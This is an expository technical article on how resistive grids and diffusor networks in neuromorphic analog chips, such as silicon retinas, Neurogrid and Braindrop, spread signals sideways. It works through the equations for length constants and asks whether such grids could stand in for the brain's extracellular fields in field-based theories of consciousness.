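# Resistive grids in analog chips as substitutes for the brain's extracellular fields

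## The question, and the terms it needs

A resistive grid is an electronic circuit in which resistors, or transistors acting as resistors, connect each point, or node, to its neighbours. A signal applied at one node spreads through the grid and weakens as it goes. Such grids became familiar through the silicon retina, a light-sensing chip whose pixels connect through circuits modelled on the first layers of the eye. *A silicon model of early visual processing* (Mead and Mahowald, 1988) describes one with 48 × 48 pixels. A resistive grid smoothed the readings of its light sensors, and the chip amplified the difference between each reading and the smoothed version.

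Most chips are designed to limit sideways influence between nearby parts of the circuit. Two wires that run close together on a digital chip form a small capacitor, so a voltage change on one can disturb the other, and designers lay out the circuit to keep the disturbance too small to turn a 0 into a 1. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theories of consciousness, describes a typical digital computer as "specifically engineered to suppress stray EM cross-talk" (EM for electromagnetic). In a silicon retina, by contrast, designers add sideways influence on purpose and choose its strength. In the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, it arises without design, because the cells are packed together in a shared, salty fluid that conducts electricity, and current crossing any cell's membrane shifts the electrical potential around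 the others.

Some theories tie consciousness to the electromagnetic field that the brain's currents produce, or to the large rhythms that go with it. Chandaria and colleagues point out that if a field theory is right, an ordinary computer is the wrong kind of physical system for consciousness, and a conscious machine might need hardware that generates and uses structured fields. A chip built to spread signals sideways may be a step in that direction, depending on what physically spreads and through what medium.

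### Neurons and the fluid around them

A neuron is a nerve cell with branching extensions. Its dendrites mostly receive signals, and its axon carries them away. A thin, nearly insulating membrane separates the fluid inside the cell from the fluid outside, which is at a different electrical potential. The membrane voltage is the inside potential minus the outside potential, which Jæger and Tveito (2026), in *Extracellular stimulation and ephaptic coupling of neurons*, write as *v* = *u*ᵢ − *u*ₑ. Anything that changes the outside potential therefore changes the membrane voltage too, even if nothing has happened inside the cell. Textbook accounts often omit this effect by treating the outside potential as fixed at zero. When the membrane voltage rises far enough at a sensitive stretch of membrane, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, called an action potential or spike, along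 the axon.

Most signals pass from one neuron to the next at chemical synapses. *Two Forms of Electrical Transmission Between Neurons* (Faber and Pereda, 2018) describes how a spike reaches the end of the axon and opens channels that let calcium in. The calcium causes the cell to release a chemical transmitter, which opens other channels in the receiving cell's membrane, and the ions that flow through them change that cell's voltage. For much of the twentieth century, physiologists argued over whether neurons communicate chemically or by direct electrical means, and both kinds of transmission turned out to exist. During the debate, they looked for a delay of one or two milliseconds as the sign of chemical transmission.

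The best-established electrical kind uses gap junctions. A gap junction is a cluster of channels that let ions pass directly from the inside of one cell to the inside of another, with each cell contributing half of every channel. According to Faber and Pereda, most gap junctions conduct in both directions, like ordinary resistors, but some conduct in only one, like diodes. They carry small, graded voltage changes as well as spikes. *On the Diverse Functions of Electrical Synapses* explains that the most basic effect of the coupling is to shrink the voltage difference between the two cells, because the current is proportional to that difference.

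The extracellular field, by contrast, arises from currents in the fluid around cells. When positive ions enter a dendrite at an excitatory synapse, an equal current leaves the cell elsewhere and returns to the synapse through the fluid. Because the fluid has some resistance, this current makes the potential differ from place to place. *The origin of extracellular fields and currents* (Buzsáki, Anastassiou and Koch, 2012) defines the extracellular field as the negative gradient of this potential, which is how steeply it falls over distance, in volts per metre. Every current across every membrane contributes, including those of glial (non-neuronal) cells, and the contributions add up at each point.

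Volume conduction is the spread of these currents and potentials through tissue and fluid. Electrodes on the scalp can detect brain signals only because of it, but it can also mislead about where a signal originates. Buzsáki and colleagues cite patients who have had one cerebral hemisphere surgically removed, but whose electrodes still register signals over the missing side.

In ephaptic coupling, the field not only reaches a neuron but also alters its membrane voltage or firing without any synapse. (Some authors also use the term for the exchange of ions between adjacent axons, as *Anatomy and physiology of the thick-tufted layer 5 pyramidal neuron* notes, but the theories of consciousness at issue concern the field.) Researchers still dispute how much ephaptic coupling matters in a healthy brain. Buzsáki and colleagues ask whether the field has a function or is, like the heartbeat, a by-product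 useful only for diagnosis. The effect is certainly small for a single cell, since potentials in the fluid differ from place to place by only about a hundredth of the voltage across a membrane, based on figures in *LFPy*, a paper on a tool for simulating recordings of these potentials. In Jæger and Tveito's simulations, one neuron could shift the timing of a neighbour's spikes through the fluid, but could trigger a spike only if the fluid conducted much worse than bulk tissue does.

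### Analog chips and a grid of five nodes

In a transistor, the voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls the current between two others. Digital circuits drive the transistor to one of two extremes, while analog chips use the intermediate values as the signal. *Analog Image Processing with Silicon Retinas*, by Strohbehn, Meitzler and colleagues, describes such chips as processing signals in continuous time and acting on analog image values, with no clock to divide the work into steps and no conversion to numbers.

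Misha Mahowald, who designed silicon retinas with Carver Mead, argued for working this way in her doctoral thesis, *VLSI Analogs of Neuronal Visual Processing* (1992). (VLSI, very large scale integration, means putting a great many transistors on one chip.) She conceded that digital coding lets a machine tolerate badly matched parts, but thought that it strips the transistor of much of its computational power. Her circuits relied heavily on subthreshold operation, in which the gate voltage is so low that the current depends on it exponentially. She compared this to the channels in a nerve membrane, whose current also depends steeply on voltage. But mismatched transistors made her first retina's picture mottled, because the variation between them was about as large as the variation in brightness within an evenly lit scene.

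The grid can be understood without knowing about transistors. In a row of five nodes, a resistor joins each node to the next, and another resistor connects each node to ground, the circuit's zero of voltage. If all the resistors are equal and the middle node is held at 100 millivolts, current flows outwards in both directions. At the next node along, part of the current drains to ground and the rest goes on to the end of the row. The voltages settle at 40 millivolts on either side of the middle and 20 millivolts at the two ends. If the resistors to ground are ten times larger, these voltages become about 84 and 76 millivolts, because less current drains to ground on the way. On a long row the voltage falls almost exponentially, so a single number can describe the fall. This is the length constant, the distance over which the voltage drops to about 37 per cent of its value.

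A silicon retina extends this row into a two-dimensional grid, in which each node has six neighbours in Mahowald's design. It also connects each node to the output of its pixel's light sensor instead of to ground, through an amplifier that acts as a resistor. The sensor pulls the node's voltage towards its own reading, the neighbouring nodes pull it towards their voltages, and it settles at an average of the sensor readings that gives nearby sensors more weight. Subtracting that average from the local reading removes most of the overall brightness and leaves the contrast in the image.

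Many later chips replace the resistors with diffusors. A diffusor is a single transistor, run at very low current, that passes current between two nodes by diffusion of charge along its channel. A diffusor circuit reproduces the currents of a linear resistive network, as *A Contrast Sensitive Silicon Retina with Reciprocal Synapses* (Boahen and Andreou, 1991) reports for the chip it describes.

### Three routes sideways

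Signals in nervous tissue spread sideways by more than one route, and the silicon retina's designers copied only one of them.

They copied the spread through the interiors of cells. In the vertebrate retina, horizontal cells lie just beneath the light receptors and connect to one another by gap junctions, which, in Mahowald's words, couple them "into a resistive sheet". A voltage at one point spreads from cell to cell and leaks away through the membranes, so the sheet holds a smoothed version of the image. Mahowald writes in her thesis that the horizontal cells inspired the chip's grid, and claims that the silicon retina was the first VLSI system to compute with a resistive network. Later designs followed the same model. In *Optic Nerve Signals in a Neuromorphic Chip I*, Zaghloul used two connected grids, one representing the horizontal cells and the other the cones, the receptors that work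 in bright light. Neither grid represents the fluid outside the cells. The current that passes through a gap junction does not flow through that fluid, and according to Buzsáki and colleagues, gap junctions contribute to the extracellular field only indirectly, by affecting how readily neurons fire.

Spread through the fluid is much harder to isolate, because neurons that share fluid usually share synapses as well. In *Modulation of intercolumnar synchronization by endogenous electric fields in cerebral cortex*, Rebollo, Telenczuk and colleagues (2021) kept slices of visual cortex alive in a dish, where the tissue produces a slow rhythm of about one cycle every four seconds. They cut each slice in two at right angles to its layers, which severed the synaptic connections between the halves but left them pressed together. When a burst of activity occurred on one side, a copy of the electrical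 wave, about 4 per cent of the original size, still appeared on the other. It also appeared with a strip of Teflon between the halves, which makes it unlikely that drifting chemicals carried it.

The researchers used puffs of glutamate, an excitatory transmitter, to speed up or slow down the rhythm on one side. In 10 of 16 slices, the rhythm on the far side shifted in the same direction. The shift took around 17 seconds to develop, and the two sides did not settle at the same frequency, so the influence was too loose to lock the rhythms together. When the team turned one half upside down, so that its upper layers faced the lower layers of its neighbour, the influence disappeared, although the electrical wave still crossed the cut. The inverted test covered only three slices, but it separates volume conduction, which occurred in those slices, from ephaptic coupling, which was not detected.

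Faber and Pereda's account of field effects suggests why a neuron's orientation should matter. External current that enters a neuron must also leave it, so it raises the membrane voltage along one stretch of the cell and lowers it along another. The cell's orientation in the field determines where the voltage rises and where it falls. Orientation has no such effect on a gap junction or on a node in a plain grid, which has a single voltage and no top or bottom.

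A chip's designed elements provide a separate route for current, which flows sideways only where a designer has drawn a path. The designer can make that path stronger or weaker, or leave it out. Nobody has this choice with brain fluid, but the fluid and the grid share some physics. *Revealing neuronal function through microelectrode array recordings* explains that the usual theory of volume conduction rests on Ohm's law and the conservation of charge. A resistive grid obeys both, so it is at least reasonable to ask whether a grid could stand in for the fluid, even though nobody designed it to. The obvious difference is their shape. The same theory treats the medium as a smooth continuum in three dimensions, as in *Frequency Dependence of Signal Power and Spatial Reach*, whereas the grid in a silicon retina is a flat mesh with a finite number of points.

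### Two questions

The first question, one for physics and physiology, is whether a resistive grid spreads signals as cortical tissue does. The answer depends on how quickly a signal fades with distance, what happens to fast and slow signals along the way, and how the signal affects the elements it reaches.

The second is whether building such spread into a machine would satisfy a theory that ties consciousness to fields or to large-scale dynamics. Here the answer depends on the theory, and the candidates fall into four families:

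- Field views hold that consciousness is, or resides in, the brain's electromagnetic field.
- Dynamics views hold that it depends on large-scale physical activity such as rhythms, and not on cell-to-cell signalling alone.
- Integrated information theory ties it to a measure, written Φ, of how far a system's causal structure exceeds that of its parts.
- Functionalism holds that having a mind depends on what a system's states do, whatever they are made of.

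A good match on the first question would not settle the second, even if the grid reproduced the spread of potential in cortex exactly. A functionalist would accept the result only to the extent that the spread affects how the system functions, and would just as readily accept a digital calculation that had the same effect. A field theorist would also ask about the electromagnetic field in the space around the chip, which could look nothing like the brain's field even if the voltages at the nodes copied the brain's potentials.

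Dynamics views give the physical comparison more weight, but they require more than signals that spread. In *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2026) distinguishes the network of spiking cells, whose role a computer can take over fairly easily, from the slower and more diffuse oscillations that span large parts of the brain. He claims that a brain does things a computer does not, however it is programmed, but not that two systems doing exactly the same things could differ in consciousness. He thinks the oscillations are probably part of what matters, though he stresses that the science is very uncertain. A program can calculate an oscillation without the machine oscillating. A grid does better on that point, since real charge moves through it. But a grid made only of resistors smooths its input and has no rhythm of its own, and Godfrey-Smith has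 in mind hardware with something like cell membranes at its nodes, in which the sizes and shapes of the parts affect how the rhythms are sustained.

A poor match would not settle the second question either. In integrated information theory, Φ depends on a circuit's actual causal structure, not on its resemblance to cortex, so a grid that spreads signals very differently from brain fluid could still have a high Φ.

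## How resistive grids and diffusor networks spread a signal

The voltage at each node of a silicon retina's grid lies between the output of the pixel's own light sensor and the voltages of the neighbouring nodes. An equation for this balance gives the length constant and, with small changes, also applies to the later chips that use diffusors.

### Current balance at one node

Let V be the node's voltage, Vᵢₙ the reading of its sensor and Vₖ the voltage of a neighbour. A conductance G (the inverse of a resistance) connects the sensor to the node, and a conductance g connects the node to each neighbour. Once the voltages have settled, the currents into the node must add up to zero:

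G(Vᵢₙ − V) + g Σ(Vₖ − V) = 0

The sum runs over all the neighbours. The node follows its sensor if G is much larger than g, and settles close to the average of its neighbours if g is much larger than G.

When the voltage changes only slightly from one node to the next, the grid behaves almost like a continuous sheet. The sum then approximates the Laplacian of the voltage, written ∇²V, which is positive where a point lies below the average of its surroundings and negative where it lies above. Dividing by G gives

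L²∇²V − V + Vᵢₙ = 0, with L = √(g/G)

Here L is the length constant, measured in node spacings. (In a grid with six neighbours per node, the geometry adds a factor of 1.5 under the root.) A signal travels far when g is high and G is low, because current then passes easily along the grid and little of it leaks out.

A long one-dimensional row has an exact solution. Suppose that one sensor has a signal and all the others read zero. Mahowald solves this case by guessing that the voltage falls by the same factor, γ, at every node. Putting Vₙ = V₀γⁿ into the node equation gives a quadratic,

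γ² − (2 + 1/L²)γ + 1 = 0

whose smaller root is

γ = 1 + 1/(2L²) − (1/L)√(1 + 1/(4L²))

*Implementing Neural Architectures Using Analog VLSI Circuits* (Maher, DeWeerth and colleagues, 1989) gives the result in this form, along with voltages measured on a chip for several values of L. With L = 5, γ is about 0.819, so each node has about 82 per cent of the voltage of the one before it, and about 13.6 per cent remains after ten nodes. The continuous equation gives e⁻², or 13.5 per cent. Even at L = 1 the grid and the continuous equation agree fairly well, at 38.2 and 36.8 per cent per node. The earlier example of five nodes with equal resistors has L = 1, but the nodes next to the middle settled at 40 millivolts instead of 38 because the row ended one node further on.

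A longer reach L weakens each sensor's effect on its own node. A single sensor raises that node to only 1/√(1 + 4L²) of its reading, or about 10 per cent when L = 5. The rest of the node's voltage comes from the other sensors. Because the equation is linear, the contributions of all the sensors add up, each with a weight proportional to γ raised to the power of its distance from the node. The weights sum to one, so the grid computes a weighted average of the readings without a separate component to add them.

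Each node also has capacitance, which must charge before the voltage can change. The capacitance divided by G is a time constant, so the grid averages over recent time as well as over space. A designer can set the time constant and the length constant independently, as Mahowald points out, because L depends only on the ratio of the two conductances.

### From a row to a sheet

In a sheet, current from a single node spreads in all directions, so the voltage falls faster than along a row. Maher and colleagues note only that the weighting in two dimensions is "more complex", but the continuous equation has a known solution around a point source, the modified Bessel function K₀(r/L), where r is the distance from the source and L is the length constant. The voltage falls steeply near the source and roughly as e^(−r/L) divided by √r far from it. With L = 5, the voltage ten nodes away is about 6.5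 per cent of the voltage one node away, compared with about 17 per cent on a row. The length constant still sets the scale, but the voltage does not fall by a fixed fraction at every step as it does on a row.

At a long, straight edge between a bright and a dark region, the response is again a simple exponential, because current flows only across the edge and not along it. Mahowald used such edges to test the theory on a chip. In her circuit, both conductances depend exponentially on a control voltage, so L should depend only on the difference between the two control voltages. When she raised both voltages together over a range of 250 millivolts, the currents changed by more than a factor of a thousand, but the shape of the response hardly changed. When she varied the difference, the rate of decay changed as predicted. The measured rate differed by a factor of about two from the rate implied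 by the transistors' dimensions. She suggested several possible causes, including uncertain pixel spacing and partly saturated resistors.

### Mead and Mahowald's retina

Each pixel in Mead and Mahowald's chip performs three steps, the first of which is to take the logarithm of the light intensity. A phototransistor turns light into a current, at about 100 electrons per photon, and the current flows through two transistors in series. Their current rises exponentially with voltage, so the voltage is proportional to the logarithm of the light intensity. This held over four or five powers of ten, starting from roughly moonlight. The difference between two logarithms depends only on the ratio of the original numbers. If one patch of a page reflects twice as much light as the next, their voltages differ by the same amount at noon and at dusk.

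In the second step, the grid averages the sensors' signals. Each sensor drives its node through an amplifier that serves as the conductance G but passes the signal in only one direction, so the grid cannot disturb the sensor. In the third step, another amplifier boosts the difference between the sensor's voltage and the grid's to produce the pixel's output.

The effect is easiest to see at an edge. Suppose the sensors on the dark side all read 0 millivolts, those on the bright side all read 100, and L is 5. The grid voltage rises gradually across the edge, so the sensor voltage minus the grid voltage is −45 millivolts at the last dark pixel and +45 at the first bright one. The size of this difference shrinks to about 17 millivolts five pixels further from the edge. Deep inside either region, the sensor and grid voltages are equal and the output is zero. Mead and Mahowald measured this pattern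 on their chip by moving an edge across the image in small steps, with the bright side about 1.6 times as bright as the dark. They found it similar to recordings from a cat's ganglion cell, one of the retina's output cells.

The grid's capacitance produces a similar effect over time. When a light comes on over a pixel, the sensor responds before the grid's average changes, so the output jumps. The output then falls as the grid catches up. It falls further for a large spot of light than for a small one, because a large spot also raises the voltage of the surrounding nodes. The chip's response took tens of milliseconds, while the mudpuppy cells that Mead and Mahowald compared it with took a second or two.

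The local average also keeps the output within range, because each pixel on the chip compares its signal with the average of its own neighbourhood. A camera that adjusts to the average brightness of a whole scene loses detail in the darkest and brightest parts. The whole chip ran on 100 microwatts, but Mead and Mahowald called their first systems "simple and stupid" compared with a real retina, let alone an animal's visual system.

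The earlier silicon retina's worst practical fault was the mottled picture that mismatched transistors produced. In *Silicon retina with adaptive photoreceptors*, Mahowald (1991) replaced the sensor with one that slowly cancels any constant offset, and fed the grid's average back to shift the sensor's working range. When she showed both chips a weak edge, it was visible at once on the new chip, but on the older one only after she had used external equipment to subtract the response to a uniform field.

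The feedback shortens the distance the signal spreads. When current raises a node's voltage, the sensor's output moves the opposite way and draws off more of the current. In the node equation, G becomes G(1 + A), where A is the strength of the feedback, and the length constant L shrinks by a factor of √(1 + A). Mahowald's capacitance estimates for a test circuit give an A of about 6, which would shorten L by a factor of about 2.6. The signal still falls exponentially with distance, so the shape of the decay alone is not enough to tell whether a grid is passive or has feedback amplifiers.

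### A resistor made of transistors

Standard manufacturing processes offered no resistor large enough for these grids, so the resistors had to be made from transistors. The patent on the retina, *Integrated sensor and processor for visual images*, gives the required resistance as 10¹¹ to 10¹³ ohms, so that voltages spread on the same time scale as the other signals. A node with a capacitance of a tenth of a picofarad charges through 10¹¹ ohms in about ten milliseconds. Through a thousand ohms it would take a tenth of a nanosecond, and the grid would have no useful memory of the recent past.

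In subthreshold operation, a transistor's current is the difference between two terms, one for each end of its channel. Zaghloul and Boahen (2006), in *A silicon retina that reproduces signals in the optic nerve*, write it in a form equivalent to

I = I₀ e^(κW) (e^(−P) − e^(−Q))

where W is the gate voltage, P and Q are the voltages at the two ends, I₀ is a constant, and κ, about 0.7, reflects the gate's imperfect control over the channel. The unit of voltage is about 25 millivolts, a scale that comes from the thermal energy of the charge carriers. If Q is 100 millivolts above P, the second term is only about 2 per cent of the first. Raising Q further changes almost nothing, and the current is then said to saturate.

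With a fixed gate voltage, one such transistor makes a poor resistor, because its conductance depends on the absolute level of the voltages at its ends as well as on the difference between them. The patent's circuit puts two transistors in series and adds a small control circuit at each node, which keeps the gate of the nearest transistor a fixed amount above that node's voltage. The absolute level then cancels out. Applying the formula to both transistors gives

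I = Iₛ tanh(ΔV / 50 mV)

where ΔV is the voltage between the nodes, Iₛ is the saturation current and tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at 1 and −1. At 10 millivolts, the current is about 20 per cent of its maximum, and at 100 millivolts it is 96 per cent. The patent describes the circuit as linear up to 100 millivolts, but by this formula the curve bends well before that. The control circuit also sets Iₛ, so an external voltage can adjust the strength of the resistors, and with it the length constant, while the chip is running.

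Mead and Mahowald welcomed the saturation because it limits the damage from a failed pixel. If a pixel's output sticks at an extreme value, an ordinary resistor would carry a large current from it into the grid and spoil the average for many nodes around it. But the node equation assumes that current is proportional to voltage, so with saturating resistors it holds only for small voltage differences between neighbours. For larger differences, doubling an input no longer doubles its effect elsewhere, and a single length constant no longer describes the spread.

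### The diffusor

The diffusor is a single transistor with a fixed gate voltage. This arrangement makes a poor resistor, but it works well in *A Contrast Sensitive Silicon Retina with Reciprocal Synapses* because Boahen and Andreou represent signals as currents instead of voltages.

In subthreshold operation, charge carriers cross the channel by diffusion. They move at random, so more leave the end where they are concentrated than the end where they are sparse, and the net current is proportional to the difference in concentration. The two exponential terms in the formula represent these concentrations. The gate voltage scales both by the same factor, which acts as the diffusivity, or how readily the carriers spread. Boahen and Andreou compare the channel to a porous membrane, with carriers in place of ions, and use the transistor to model a gap junction whose area a designer can adjust electrically.

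At each node, another transistor carries a current that depends exponentially on the node's voltage. This current is therefore proportional to the concentration at that end of the diffusor, so the current through the diffusor is proportional to the difference between the currents at its two nodes. The node equation still holds with currents in place of voltages and e raised to a multiple of the gate voltage in place of g/G. If κ is 0.75, the value Boahen and Andreou use, raising the gate voltage by about 46 millivolts quadruples this exponential term and doubles the length constant.

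Boahen and Andreou report that the diffusor works over at least five powers of ten in current. The saturating resistor is linear over only tens of millivolts, and each connection needs two transistors and a share of a control circuit. A diffusor network differs slightly from a network of ordinary resistors because κ is not exactly 1.

### Two coupled layers

Boahen and Andreou's retina has 90 × 92 pixels and two grids of diffusors, one for the cones and one for the horizontal cells. Each cone excites the horizontal cell at its position, which inhibits the cone. The coupling is weak between cones and strong between horizontal cells. Light on one cone therefore has a strong excitatory effect close by and a weaker inhibitory effect that reaches further.

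Let I be the current from the light sensor, C the activity of the cones, H that of the horizontal cells, and a and b the coupling strengths within the cone and horizontal-cell grids. In a simplified linear version of the circuit, Boahen and Andreou obtain

H = I + a∇²C
C = U − b∇²H

where U is a constant current. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

ab ∇²∇²H + H = I

This is a form of the biharmonic equation, which contains the Laplacian of a Laplacian. Researchers in computer vision already used it to fit a smooth surface to noisy data. The product ab determines how much the fit favours smoothness over the data, and the length scale is now the fourth root of ab.

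In a single passive grid, the voltage around a lit pixel falls towards zero without changing sign, but in the one-dimensional version of the two-layer equations, the response oscillates as it decays. A lit point raises the activity of the cones out to about 1.1 times the fourth root of ab, and lowers it beyond that. Spread through the grids therefore gives the cones an excited centre and an inhibited surround, without the separate amplifier that the 1988 retina needed to subtract the average.

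Boahen and Andreou measured the response on a test chip with a single row of 25 pixels. They put 50 nanoamperes into the middle pixel and 10 into each of the others, then varied the gate voltages of the diffusors. Stronger coupling between cones widened both the centre and the surround and lowered the peak. Stronger coupling between horizontal cells also widened the response but raised the peak, because the inhibition spread out and weakened locally.

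The signal also spread farther in brighter light. The activity of the horizontal cells sets the strength of the cone diffusors in this circuit, so a brighter scene couples the cones more tightly. The linear theory predicts that the width of the spread grows as the fourth root of the light intensity. Boahen and Andreou raised the input at the middle pixel from 0.5 to 500 nanoamperes, keeping the background at one-fifth of that input. The width roughly doubled with each tenfold increase, which is closer to a cube root. They attribute the difference to a side effect in one of the transistors. This widening in bright light is a problem for a model of the eye because, according to Mahowald, real receptors average over a larger area in dim light, where pooling helps to overcome noise.

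A later chip uses two grids that influence each other in a similar way, and adds a model of the retina's inner layers. Its horizontal cells control both the coupling between cones and the conductance of each cone's membrane. Zaghloul and Boahen write that adjusting the two together prevents the changes in spatial tuning that occurred in earlier attempts at light adaptation. The cone signal weakens as a result, and the horizontal cells compensate by adjusting the strength of their own input from the cones. Zaghloul's mathematical analysis shows that the sensitivity of this outer layer is proportional to the ratio of the two grids' length constants, so the spread of signals also affects how strongly the chip responds. *Optic Nerve Signals in a Neuromorphic Chip II* (Zaghloul and Boahen, 2004) reports that the chip has 5,760 phototransistors and 3,600 outputs that fire spikes, and consumes 62.7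 milliwatts when each output fires 45 times a second.

Zaghloul and Boahen's chip was meant to run without outside adjustment, but when they tested its light adaptation, they had to change the coupling between horizontal cells by hand to compensate for stray currents that light caused in the silicon. Currents in nominally identical transistors varied by 20 to 25 per cent. In one test with a moving pattern of stripes, 2,035 of the 3,600 outputs never fired, many of them near the chip's edge. The results that match those from animals are averages over whole columns of pixels.

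The chip's silicon neurons also affected each other through undesigned cross-talk, which tended to make them fire together in bright light or with large stimuli. Zaghloul and Boahen call this "ephatic interactions", evidently meaning ephaptic, and treat it as a distortion of the response. Neighbouring circuits on a real chip can therefore affect each other through paths that nobody drew, but a designer can set the length constant only for the drawn paths.

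### Smoothing motion and depth

The inputs in the node equation can represent quantities other than brightness. The voltages settle at the values that minimise the sum of G(V − Vᵢₙ)² over all nodes and g(V − Vₖ)² over all links. The first term penalises departures from the data and the second penalises differences between neighbours, so a grid will smooth any quantity that varies gradually across an image. A designer can also use the grid to fill gaps in the data by setting G to zero at the nodes that have none, which then take the average of their neighbours.

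Maher and colleagues mention chips from the same laboratory that estimate uniform motion and depth, and others that use resistive networks to reconstruct surfaces from sparse, noisy samples. This kind of reconstruction suits depth because a chip can match some points in two images with confidence and others with very little. Mahowald's thesis includes such a chip, which compares the images from two one-dimensional retinas. Representing each depth estimate as a voltage makes it easy to interpolate a surface between estimates, and the surface then helps the chip choose between possible matches.

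Smoothing distorts the signal at the boundary of an object, where depth or motion changes abruptly. In the edge example with L = 5, the grid turned a sharp step into a slope that extended for several nodes on each side. A saturating resistor helps if the step is large enough, because it limits the current across the boundary. Maher and colleagues describe networks that divide an image into smooth regions in this way. But the grid spreads the step over many links, so only about 10 of the 100 millivolts in the example fall across the link at the edge, which is well within the resistor's linear range.

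A resistive fuse conducts like a resistor when the voltage across it is small, but above a chosen limit its current falls to zero and the link opens. The two sides of the grid then settle separately, and the signal is smooth within each. Mahowald's depth chip contains a fuse circuit, and she recorded the chip's response to a pattern of random dots with and without the fuses. The drawback is that fuses make the grid's equations nonlinear, so the same inputs can have more than one stable solution, and the one the grid reaches can depend on the order in which the links open.

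### What recent vision sensors keep

The event camera, or dynamic vision sensor, is the best-known descendant of the silicon retina, but its standard form has no lateral grid. Its pixels report changes in brightness instead of sending complete pictures at regular intervals. *Neural Ganglion Sensors* (2025) traces the camera to Mahowald and Mead's retina, and the survey *Event-based Vision* (2019) gives its more immediate origin as a later silicon retina that read out whole frames.

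According to *Event-Based Vision in Space* (2026), each pixel measures the logarithm of the light falling on it and compares this with the value at its last report. When the difference exceeds a threshold, the pixel sends its position, the time and a sign for brighter or darker. Each pixel works independently of the others, typically with a time resolution of about a microsecond. Commercial versions include Prophesee's Metavision sensors and Sony's IMX636. *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026) describes the same two main parts in each pixel, a logarithmic light sensor and a circuit that takes differences over time. *A Retina-Inspired Pathway to Real-Time Motion Prediction inside Image Sensors* (2025) presents the pixel as a model of the retina's bipolar cells, which receive the difference between the receptors and the horizontal cells. Its list of components also includes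 a buffer and two threshold circuits, but nothing that corresponds to the horizontal cells.

The event camera therefore keeps the logarithm and the subtraction, but compares each pixel with its own past instead of with its neighbours. The early designs already allowed this. Mahowald notes that as the resistance between nodes rises, γ approaches zero and her pixel responds only to changes over time, with no lasting output. In the patent, the user can switch off the grid by setting a current to zero. When detecting movement, the comparison over time is enough to remove the steady background, but it cannot remove a change that affects the whole scene at once. A flickering lamp can make every pixel respond, whereas subtracting a fast enough local average would cancel most of the flicker.

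Some researchers want pixels to interact with their neighbours again. *Neural Ganglion Sensors* describes Li and Delbrück's centre-surround dynamic vision sensor, a design that compares each pixel with its surroundings before detecting changes. They suggested building it with an adjustable conductance at each pixel and lateral resistors made of polysilicon, a form of silicon that chipmakers deposit in thin layers. That would restore both g and G, but as of the 2025 paper it was a proposal for future hardware. *Programmable Silicon Retina on Pixel Processor Array* (2026) uses a chip with a small processor at every pixel, so a program can average neighbouring values without a dedicated network of resistors.

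## Chips that spread signals among silicon neurons

A silicon neuron is a circuit that collects incoming current on a capacitor and produces a spike when the capacitor's voltage reaches a threshold. Kwabena Boahen, who designed the diffusor retina with Andreou, later worked on three systems that combine large arrays of these neurons with a grid: Neurotrope 1, Neurogrid and Braindrop. Charge diffuses along transistor channels in all three, as it does in the diffusor retina. The grid takes the place of the branches of nerve cells in Neurogrid and Braindrop, but in Neurotrope 1, the oldest of the three, it represents the medium outside the cells.

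### One spike for a hundred neurons

A neuron in the cortex connects to thousands of others, and a flat chip has no room for that many wires. Designers therefore send most spikes digitally. When a neuron fires, the chip transmits the neuron's address over a shared link, and a memory lists where the spike should go. Editing the list changes which neurons are connected. However, *Neurogrid*, a paper by the designers of the Stanford system of that name, notes that a digital link can activate only a limited number of connections per second. Analog wires avoid this limit because inputs add up on the same wire.

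Neurogrid uses both methods. It has sixteen chips, each with 256 × 256 neurons, or just over a million in total. A spike travels digitally to one place on a chip, where it produces a current that spreads through a local grid to nearby neurons. The user sets the radius of the spread. With a radius of six neurons, one incoming signal makes about a hundred connections, roughly the number of positions inside a circle of that radius (about 113 on a square array). This spread increases the sixty million connections that the digital links can provide to six billion.

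The designers chose this arrangement because a cortical axon branches profusely in one small area, runs on for some distance, and then branches again. Nearby neurons therefore receive signals from mostly the same axons, and the grid reproduces one such patch of branching. *Braindrop* (Neckar, Fok and colleagues, 2018), a paper on Neurogrid's successor, describes the same kind of spread on the receiving side, where signals travel through dendrites to many cell bodies. In both descriptions, the grid represents the branches of cells and the synapses between them, and nothing in the design represents the extracellular fluid.

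Most of the six billion connections are not independent of one another. A user can choose where each digital spike arrives, but the hundred or so neurons around that point all receive the signal, which weakens with distance. This suits a model of cortex in which neighbours have similar inputs, but not a network in which adjacent neurons need unrelated ones.

### Why Braindrop needs its neurons to differ

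Braindrop has 4,096 neurons in 0.65 square millimetres. Its users write differential equations, and software assigns each step of the calculation to a pool of neurons. The firing rate of neuron *j* in a pool, in the notation of a talk by Boahen (2019), is

aⱼ(x) = G(αⱼ(eⱼ · x) + βⱼ)

Here x is the input, a list of numbers that defines a direction in space, and eⱼ is the direction the neuron responds to most strongly. The gain αⱼ and the offset βⱼ determine how steeply the neuron responds and where it starts to fire. G converts current into a firing rate.

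To calculate a function of x, the software looks for weights that bring the weighted sum of the neurons' firing rates as close as possible to that function. This works only if the neurons respond to x in different ways. If they all had the same response curve, every weighted sum would be a multiple of that curve, no matter how many neurons were in the pool.

The mesh helps provide this variety. Braindrop stores preferred directions only for certain nodes, called tap points, where current enters the mesh. The current weakens as it spreads, so a neuron's distance from each tap point determines the mixture it receives. This avoids storing a separate direction for every neuron, which would take a lot of memory, and sending every input to every neuron, which would take a lot of digital traffic.

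Suppose two tap points lie ten nodes apart on a row with a length constant of 5 nodes. One injects the first number of a two-number input, and the other injects the second. Two nodes from the first tap point, the numbers arrive at 67 and 20 per cent of full strength, so a neuron there responds best to inputs about 17 degrees from the first axis. Halfway between the tap points, both numbers arrive at 37 per cent, and the preferred direction is 45 degrees. If both tap points injected the same signal, every neuron between them would have the same preferred direction.

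Neckar and colleagues calculate that four tap points are enough for 256 neurons when the input is two numbers. Ninety per cent of all possible directions then lie within about 4 degrees of some neuron's preferred direction. For three numbers, nine tap points are enough, with gaps of up to about 11 degrees. Each further number doubles the tap points needed, because the flat mesh cannot represent the extra directions without distortion. Neckar and colleagues suggest that stacking thinned chips could produce a three-dimensional diffusor mesh, which would accommodate one more number.

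### Mismatched transistors

The transistor mismatch that mottled the picture from Mahowald's first retina is partly useful in Braindrop, because it automatically gives the neurons different gains and offsets. In Boahen's measurements of 484 Braindrop neurons at 26°C, firing thresholds and maximum rates varied widely.

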